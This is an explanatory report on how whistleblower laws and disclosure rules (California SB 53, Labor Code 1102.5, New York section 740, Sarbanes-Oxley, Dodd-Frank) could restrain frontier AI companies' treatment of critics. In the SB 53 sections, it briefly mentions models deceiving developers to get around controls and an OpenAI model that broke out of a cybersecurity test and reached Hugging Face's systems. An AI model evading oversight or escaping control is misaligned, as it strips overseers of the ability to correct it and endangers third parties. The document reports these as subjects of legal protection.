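# Whistleblower protections and transparency obligations as checks on how frontier AI companies treat their critics

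## How insiders and disclosure rules could restrain an AI company's treatment of its critics

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Transparency obligations legally require companies to publish information or report it to an authority. Both apply in part to the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The AI-specific laws deal mainly with physical catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

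Critics of AI companies also allege that the companies have used subpoenas, restrictive contracts, dismissals and hidden political money against them. Much of the evidence for or against these allegations is held by the companies themselves. Whether the law can restrain such conduct therefore depends a good deal on what employees can safely reveal and what companies must disclose.

### The companies, their critics and the conduct at issue

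The working definitions come from SB 53, a law that California enacted in September 2025. The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and only this group has the heavier publication duties. In practice the term covers a handful of firms. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reported that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November 2026 to freeze frontier AI development.

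Those plaintiffs are clearly critics. So is Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit that the California Legislature's analysis lists as one of SB 53's sponsors. Some critics hold office, like Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote that state's AI legislation and ran for Congress in 2026. Others are journalists, or people who work or used to work for the companies. Current and former staff at frontier companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who had stayed endorsed the concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

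Most of the accusations about the treatment of critics concern OpenAI, and one example of each kind gives the range.

- **Subpoenas.** In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, during a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, as Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported; NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them. These were third-party subpoenas: legal demands for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the case.
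- **Restrictive contracts.** In 2024 OpenAI faced a public dispute over exit agreements that included non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a person to criticise the company.
- **Dismissals.** At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information by its own account, and for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers by theirs, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) set out.
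- **Undisclosed political spending.** In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that monitors election money, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs had concealed who really received more than $10.5 million. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.)

The money behind those super PACs came mostly from technology investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, rather than from OpenAI itself. The network paid for ads attacking Bores, but a rival network that favours tighter regulation, and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, spent money supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million.

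### Unlawful, secret and legitimate

Companies may send subpoenas, keep secrets, dismiss people and pay for political advertising. Each of these acts can be illegal, legal but hidden from the public, or ordinary self-defence, and outsiders often cannot see the facts that determine which.

| Conduct | Unlawful | Lawful but secret | Ordinary self-defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party subpoena | Misusing court procedure for an end outside the lawsuit | Private reasons for choosing whom to serve | Seeking evidence that bears on a real dispute |
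| Restrictive contract | Barring safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general | Exit terms that both sides agree to keep confidential | Protecting trade secrets |
| Dismissal | Punishing a disclosure that the law protects | Giving the public no reason | Removing someone who leaked security details |
| Political spending | Filing false or incomplete reports | Giving to a nonprofit that need not name its donors | Lobbying or advertising openly |

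The 2025 subpoenas show how hard it can be to determine a company's motive. Calvin called them intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk and that the company wanted to uncover any ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The subpoenas are consistent with both accounts. Their breadth is some evidence of purpose, but what executives and lawyers wrote to each other before sending them would be better evidence.

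California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. "Reasonable belief" is the usual standard, and it means the employee may be mistaken but must have had good grounds. An employee who exposes something lawful but embarrassing generally gets no such protection. SB 53 makes an exception by also protecting certain safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a rule. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of listed kinds that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the exception would not cover reporting a plan to discredit a nonprofit.

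The main legal tool for lawful secrets is therefore a duty to publish, though some secrets should remain protected. Every litigant hides its legal strategy from the other side, and attorney-client privilege exists to allow this. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice from compelled disclosure. Secrecy alone is weak evidence that a company intends to silence anyone.

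### The whistleblowing chain

An insider's disclosure can restrain a company only if four conditions are met. Someone must know about the conduct. That person must have a protected route for revealing it, meaning one for which the law forbids retaliation such as dismissal, demotion or legal action. The information must reach a recipient with the power to act, and a consequence must follow.

An AI company's lawyers would know why it subpoenaed a particular nonprofit. Policy staff know which bills the company is working against and which coalitions it supports. Communications staff know what the company told those coalitions and what it left out, and finance staff know where the money went. A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities would ordinarily see none of this until it became public.

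SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protections to a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it. A lobbyist or an accountant is unlikely to qualify. Even a covered employee gets these protections only for reports about catastrophic danger or violations of the Act's own transparency rules. Covered employees therefore mostly do not know about tactics against critics, and the protections are for reports on other subjects. Everyone else on staff relies on section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place.

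Some of the people who know how a company treats its critics may not be employees, because companies hire outside law firms, consultants and advertising agencies for this sort of work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations fed into SB 53, described whether to extend whistleblower protections to contractors as a central question. It also observed that existing protections are generally weaker in the private sector than in the public sector.

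*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post about the 2026 dismissals by Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI. According to Bullock, existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, to law enforcement or to someone inside the company, but not those who go to the press or to private groups. He thought that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably should not be protected. There is a reasonable case for that view, because an AI company holds information that could do real damage in the wrong hands, and an employee may misjudge who can keep it safe. But these limits also mean that insiders cannot safely disclose a company's tactics to the nonprofits and journalists it targets.

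Fear also discourages insiders from speaking out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of companies' safety promises, warns that staff may censor themselves because they worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, and that a rising company valuation, in which everyone shares, may add to the pressure. Its proposed remedies include anonymous reporting and a plain explanation from management of what the agreements forbid. Even criticizing a tactic already in the news can feel dangerous. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly to the 2025 subpoenas and described doing so as "possibly a risk to my whole career".

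A manager who receives a report can correct the problem quickly but may also be the person who ordered it. A state attorney general can demand documents and sue, but needs staff who understand those documents. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that whistleblower programmes work better when they have adequate staff and funding and offer financial rewards, legal protection, anonymity, and advice for people still deciding whether to report. Because everyone in the sample came forward, the study can show what whistleblowers encountered but is a poor guide to how many others stayed silent, and why.

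Whistleblower laws mostly govern what happens to the employee, so it is easy to overlook what happens to the company after a report. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court to halt retaliation while the case proceeds, and lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins. Even if a law protected employees perfectly, the reported conduct could continue if the agency that received the report had no rule to enforce against it.

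### The transparency chain

In principle, a disclosure rule can work even if no employee is brave enough to speak out. The rule must cover the fact in question, the company must file accurately, someone must read the filing, and a penalty or public reaction must follow.

SB 53's main weakness for critics is its narrow coverage. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The Act does not require them to publish their subpoenas, exit terms or donations. Election law requires some disclosure of political spending, since super PACs must report who funds them and whom they pay. But dark money groups can spend on elections without disclosing their funders, so a donor able to use both kinds of group can choose how much the public learns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence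 Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

Even a disclosure rule that covers the right fact fails if the filing is misleading. The two super PACs in the May 2026 complaint reported their payments, but the Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two new companies they named as recipients merely passed the money on.

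Disclosures also have to be read to work as a check. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company signed on 22 January 2026 and filed in California, identifies a campaign committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI". Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, drawing on reporting by the *San Francisco Standard*, recounts that child-safety groups and others supported the coalition without realising that OpenAI was behind it. The coalition's outreach messages and website had not mentioned the company. One nonprofit leader spoke of "a very grimy feeling". The filing was public, but few charities would think to search a state register before answering an outreach email.

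Professional readers can trace this money better than voters can. Sledge used federal election records to trace the AI networks' spending. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns, drawing on Google's public archive of political ads. One group's ad praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while another ad promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who saw only one of them would not have known that AI money was behind both.

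The consequences of exposure vary widely. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026, so the maximum fine per violation is about a millionth of either company's value. Public and internal reaction may matter more. Curi reported that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers had openly criticised the group. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff pressure contributed, and the group was also facing a wider public backlash. Either way, researchers could hardly have objected to the donor without knowing about him.

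### Where the two chains meet

New disclosure rules can also widen whistleblower protection without any change to whistleblower law. Suppose a finance employee in California knows that the company is paying for a campaign group through an intermediary. If no law requires anyone to report the payment, an employee who exposes it has probably broken a confidentiality agreement. If the law does require a report and the company files a false one, the payment is evidence of a violation, and section 1102.5 protects an employee who discloses it to a government agency.

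Insiders also help disclosure rules work, because outsiders can read a filing but often cannot tell whether it is true. The Campaign Legal Center could build its complaint from public records partly because the two payee companies had been careless, if the allegation is right: they were formed on the same day, listed Nevada mail centres as their addresses and had no websites. Had they been slightly more careful, those clues would not have existed, and only someone who had seen the invoices could have reported the problem.

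## When general employment and securities law protects a disclosure

No single American statute determines whether a company may lawfully punish an employee for disclosing wrongdoing. By default, no federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety, food and securities fraud, and the states have filled some of the gaps.

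Whether a law protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what they report, whom they tell, and what they believe. The person has to meet all four requirements under the same law. A statute that covers only employees does not protect a contractor, even one who takes excellent evidence to the right agency. The belief requirement is usually the easiest to meet, because most of these statutes require only a reasonable belief.

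### California: Labor Code sections 1102.5 and 1102.6

The Institute for Law & AI ranks section 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for people who work on frontier models, because most of them are in California. The statute (reproduced by FindLaw) covers employees in every industry and role, whether or not reporting problems is part of their job, so an accountant or a lobbyist has the same rights as a safety researcher.

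Independent contractors do not have the same protection as employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might, however, persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

The disclosure must concern a violation of a statute or noncompliance with a local, state or federal rule. This covers a false campaign finance report or a fraud on investors, but not conduct that is harmful yet legal.

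An employee who makes a report needs only reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation. Section 1102.5 also protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but that provision doesn't mention belief and requires that the activity "would result in a violation". If a doubtful payment turns out to be legal, someone who reported it is therefore on safer ground than someone who refused to process it.

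Employees may go to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The state attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. A company may not retaliate because it suspects someone is about to report.

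The section does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches attorney-client privilege or reveals trade secrets, an exception that could matter a great deal at an AI company. Much of what a safety researcher knows is arguably a trade secret, and much of what a company lawyer knows about a subpoena is privileged. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people from civil and criminal liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not itself give them a right to keep their jobs.

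The employee must also show that the report contributed to the punishment, and California law is fairly generous to employees on this point. In the leading case, Wallen Lawson, who stocked shelves in Lowe's stores for the paint manufacturer PPG, alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG eventually ended the practice, but the supervisor stayed in charge of Lawson. Lawson's sales and evaluations were poor, and PPG fired him some months later.

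A federal trial court ruled against Lawson using a test borrowed from discrimination law. Under that test, once PPG had offered a legitimate reason for firing him, Lawson had to prove that the reason was a pretext, and he could not. Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, writing for the California Supreme Court, held that courts must use the test in section 1102.6 instead. It has two steps:

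1. The employee shows that whistleblowing was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment.
2. The employer must then show, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

This means an employee with a mediocre performance record can still win, which matters because companies seldom fire anyone for only one documented reason.

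An employee who sues successfully can recover damages and legal fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Institute for Law & AI calls the penalty meagre, and it is for a large frontier developer. The lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent, since it lets the employee demand the company's internal messages about the dismissal.

### New York: Labor Law section 740

New York's equivalent covers more people and more subjects. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* includes former employees and individual independent contractors. It protects reports of conduct that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A freelance model tester who finds a serious hazard but no breach of any law could rely on section 740 in Manhattan, but not on section 1102.5 in San Francisco.

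The earlier version of the law, which Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* preserves, combined the two grounds. The employee generally had to report an actual violation that also created a danger to public health or safety. The law now protects an employee who reports a false political filing, but the earlier version would not have, because such a filing endangers nobody's health.

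New York law protects workers' disclosures to a supervisor or a "public body", a term that includes individual legislators and their staff. An employee could therefore take evidence of a violation to a politician such as Alex Bores. California's statute refers to agencies and to public bodies holding an inquiry, so a private conversation with a legislator there is less certain to be protected.

Before going to a public body, however, a New York employee must make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. California has no such requirement. New York makes exceptions, including for imminent danger, for a reasonable fear that the company would destroy evidence, and for a supervisor who already knows and will not act. The last two would often apply to a payment that management itself had arranged, but the employee would later have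 to justify that belief in court.

New York's section 740 also requires less proof from employers. An employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and it does not need clear and convincing evidence. A court may award punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation, but it may also order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

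### Federal securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Section 806, set out in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, forbids retaliation by companies that have securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under it. These are mostly companies with publicly traded shares. The ban also applies to their contractors and agents, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it can protect the employees of those outside firms. That could help staff at law firms and consultancies that deal with a company's critics.

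Sarbanes-Oxley covers fewer subjects than the state laws: mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, and breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or of federal law on shareholder fraud. The employee must reasonably believe that one of these has occurred. They may report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate.

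An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, whose workplace safety agency, OSHA, handles the claim. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can sue in federal court. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay, and a company cannot use an employment contract to force these claims into private arbitration.

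The burden of proof has the same two steps as California's, and the Supreme Court clarified the first in February 2024. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his research was independent. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it, and UBS later dismissed him. A jury found in his favor, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a whistleblower must show that the report contributed to the dismissal but need not show that the employer intended to retaliate (Justia, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2024).

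Murray still lost in 2025, when the appeals court ruled that the trial judge's instructions to the jury were too loose. The judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision, but the appeals court held that whistleblowing "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. The ruling spared UBS a verdict of $903,300 and another $1.77 million in legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again that November, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025).

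That stricter test applies in federal courts in New York. Murray argued that at least ten other federal appeals courts use the looser one, and Kruger quoted the looser wording when explaining California law. A whistleblower in San Francisco therefore probably has less to prove about causation than one in Manhattan. California's statute is less favourable to whistleblowers on intent, since Kruger accepted that a claim under it requires proof of retaliatory intent.

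The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers more employers but protects disclosures to far fewer recipients. Its ban on retaliation begins with the words "No employer", so it applies to private companies too (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2020). But it protects only a "whistleblower", which the Act defines as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied that definition literally and held 9–0 that an employee who had complained only inside his company had no claim under the Act (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). Later SEC rules require the employee to report to the SEC "in writing" before the retaliation happens (SEC, *Whistleblower Protections*). A separate rule, 21F-17, forbids companies to obstruct such reports.

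National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty* explains that Dodd-Frank protects a complaint to a manager only if the employee had also told the SEC about the same matter before the company retaliated. This gives employees an odd incentive to go to the SEC first, because those who trust the company to fix the problem have weaker rights. An employee who reported only internally must rely on state law or on Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a 180-day deadline, according to Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018).

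### What Anthropic's listing changes, and what protects staff at private companies

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Companies that trade on an American exchange must register their shares under the Securities Exchange Act, so Sarbanes-Oxley now protects Anthropic's employees. It already protected employees of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

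The listing gives Anthropic's staff a federal claim if they face retaliation for reporting a suspected securities violation, even if they report it only to a manager, and also protects them if they take the concern to a member of Congress. They can bring the claim in court even if their contracts require arbitration. The listing also widens what they can report, because listed companies must publish regular financial reports and SEC rules forbid anyone to falsify their accounting records. If someone at a listed company disguised a political payment as consulting fees in its books, an employee who told a manager would probably have protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. At a private company, the same entry might not break any SEC rule.

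The listing adds less protection for staff in California than it appears to, because Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law and so already protected an employee who reported securities fraud to a manager. The added protection probably matters most to employees in states with weaker laws and to people at outside firms. It does little for someone who wants to report a dangerous model or an aggressive lobbying campaign, unless the company has also misled investors about it.

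Employees of private companies rely mainly on state law. They can also use Dodd-Frank if they report to the SEC in writing, because a private company that sells shares can commit securities fraud. Where no statute applies, courts in many states still forbid firings that violate a clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even lawyers often cannot predict whether a court will apply that rule. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime to retaliate against informants, as the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* notes. This applies to private employers too, but only if the employee gave federal law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime, and only prosecutors can bring the case.

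### Joint action over working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, though not a whistleblower law, sometimes protects speech that the other statutes do not. It lets most private-sector employees, with or without a union, act together for "mutual aid or protection" over matters such as pay and working conditions. The Act probably protects two researchers who jointly protest against a restrictive exit agreement, even if they don't believe the company has broken any law. It can also protect employees who seek better conditions through channels outside the company, such as appeals to legislators, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978).

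The Act is less useful to the people who know most about how a company treats its critics. It excludes supervisors, independent contractors and managers who shape company policy, so a head of public affairs would have no rights under it. It also protects only some kinds of disclosure. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. By the same reasoning, researchers who told reporters that a model was dangerous would have a weak claim unless they connected the danger to their own working conditions. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves and must instead file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, generally within six months.

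### Why journalists and nonprofits fall outside

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited computer controls at Boeing. In 2007 they complained to management about pressure to give good ratings and about the role of outside contractors in the audits. Both later gave information to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, which published an article about weaknesses in Boeing's systems. Boeing monitored their work email, found their messages to the reporter and fired both men for releasing company information without permission.

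The auditors argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected their disclosures to a newspaper because it covers employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or regulators, and officials might read the story. Silverman (2011) rejected this argument for the federal appeals court that covers California in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*. He reasoned that if the law protected disclosures to a newspaper because the story might reach an official, it would also protect disclosures to almost anyone else. The court left open whether a different clause, on assisting legal proceedings, might sometimes protect disclosures to the press.

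The same reasoning excludes nonprofits, and the California and New York statutes also omit both groups from their lists of permitted recipients. It is therefore hard to argue that any of these laws covers contact with outside researchers, which OpenAI's dismissed safety staff say was one reason they lost their jobs.

Silverman found that Congress had wanted to protect reports to people with the authority to act on them. There are both security and commercial arguments for limiting protection. Leaked information could do real damage, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff.

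Critics of the limit reply that official channels can be slow or powerless. The Department of Labor had the Boeing auditors' complaints for more than nine months before it acknowledged their right to go to court instead. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that California's attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken.

Publicity can work faster than the law. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

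Protecting press disclosures is also workable, at least in government. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who make "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing, and courts have applied it to leaks to the press, though not where the law requires secrecy. In the Boeing case, the National Whistleblowers Center proposed a more flexible rule for companies, according to Whistleblower Network News. Judges would weigh the employer's legitimate interests against how reasonably the employee had acted, as a court did in a discrimination case when it protected an employee's press conference.

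The security argument is strong for model weights or for test results that would help someone build a weapon. It is much weaker for political spending or pressure on a nonprofit, where publication endangers nobody and the company is mainly protecting its reputation. The European Union's whistleblower directive is a compromise for breaches of EU law in the fields it covers. Sensitive information usually goes to officials first, but the directive protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public.

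### One suspected false filing, four recipients

Suppose a finance employee at a publicly traded AI company in San Francisco notices that a state campaign report names an intermediary, rather than her employer, as the source of a payment. The company's books record the same payment as consulting fees. She has reasonable grounds to think both entries are false, and she has not contacted the SEC. The table shows whether each law would protect her if she told one person. The New York column assumes she works in New York instead.

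| Recipient | California section 1102.5 | New York section 740 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the false accounting entry | No |
| State attorney general | Yes | Yes, if she told a supervisor first or an exception applies | Probably not, because the listed agencies are federal | No |
| Journalist | No | No | No | No |
| Nonprofit | No | No | No | No |

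The National Labor Relations Act would not help her with any of the four, because she is acting alone and a false campaign report is not a working condition. If she wrote to the SEC about the accounting entry, Dodd-Frank would protect that report and a later complaint to her manager about the same entry.

She could also start with a lawyer, including one at a nonprofit that advises whistleblowers. The trade secrets immunity covers what she tells a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation, and the lawyer could then approach the attorney general for her.

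An employee who told a journalist as well as the attorney general would take a greater risk than one who told the attorney general alone, because the company could argue that it fired her for the leak. In California it would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done so even if she had never gone to the attorney general. A written ban on unauthorised contact with the press, like Boeing's, would make that easier to prove, especially if the company had fired other people for breaking it.

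## Whistleblower laws written for AI companies

An AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law, and most general whistleblower statutes do not protect an employee who reports such a danger. Thirteen current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees complained about this gap in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Since then, California has enacted whistleblower rules for AI companies in SB 53, the European Union has applied its existing whistleblower directive to its AI Act, and members of Congress have proposed several more rules.

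### Who may report under SB 53, and about what

SB 53 gives employees of frontier developers two levels of protection. The first lets all of them report a violation of the Act, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework. Section 1102.5 already protected reports of illegal conduct, so the Act extended that protection by creating new legal duties for companies. The Institute for Law & AI considers this extension the law's major success. Employees previously had no protection for telling the authorities that a company's claims about its safety framework were untrue.

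Only covered employees may also report a danger that breaks no rule. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines them by their responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, of which it lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property damage;
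- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the list includes stolen weights, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the team that studies catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to guess, and one who wrongly assumes they are covered has no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

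The notice rules may help a little. A company must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year and getting an acknowledgement. If the company chooses to write, its staff would at least learn whether it regards them as covered.

Under SB 53, a covered employee must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but the harm need not have happened yet. A San Francisco Public Press comparison of several laws misreads the Act as not protecting reports made before harm occurs. Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but the Act uses them to determine who counts as a covered employee. That employee may report a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable one.

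### How large the danger must be

Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

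The table applies the definition to some invented cases.

| What the employee foresees | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model helps make a chemical weapon, and one attack kills 10 people and seriously injures 41 | Yes | 51 casualties |
| The same attack kills 10 and seriously injures 40 | No | 50 is not more than 50 |
| A model helps with 100 unconnected chemical attacks, each of which kills 5 | Probably not | 500 deaths, but only 5 in each incident |
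| A model acting alone launches a cyberattack that does $1.2 billion in damage | Yes | Over $1 billion |
| The same attack does $900 million in damage and seriously injures 45 people | No | It misses both thresholds, and they cannot be added together |
| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that does $5 billion in damage | No | Humans were in charge |
| A model escapes its developer's control, and the only loss is $5 billion off the developer's share value | No | Lost equity value does not count |

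The Act sets no minimum probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A covered employee could therefore report a 1% chance of an incident that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths, if a court would regard 1% as material. An incident that would kill 40 people falls outside the definition even if it is almost certain to happen.

An employee needs only reasonable grounds, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, overstated the problem when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would do. But the Institute for Law & AI is probably right that the thresholds will discourage people. The risks at an AI company are new and hard to quantify, and employees have to estimate a death toll before deciding whether to endanger their careers. The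 institute found no precedent for a 50-casualty threshold in whistleblower law, and New York's statute can apply to a serious danger to one person.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An autonomous cyberattack is the type of conduct SB 53 addresses, but to be protected, a covered employee who saw this one coming would also have needed good grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

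Lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk either. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can be deadly, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The exemption could matter more as the military buys more AI. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the law passed.

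### Where a report may go

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, to a "federal authority", to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means the California or the US Attorney General, but this makes little practical difference because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

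Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that office is not a listed recipient for a covered employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law. An employee who thinks the company has broken the law can report to the office under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

The public will learn little from these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and nonprofits cannot use it to obtain them. The attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. From 2027 the attorney general must also give the Legislature and governor an anonymised, combined summary of the reports each year.

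The attorney general may not be able to act on a technical warning. The state's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, and told legislators that it could not do that work without new money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the attorney general's office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

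Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses, although the Act does not expressly forbid anyone from passing it on to them.

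The quarterly rule is probably the most useful part of this system, because it stops a middle manager from hiding a complaint from the board. Directors who have seen a warning will also find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

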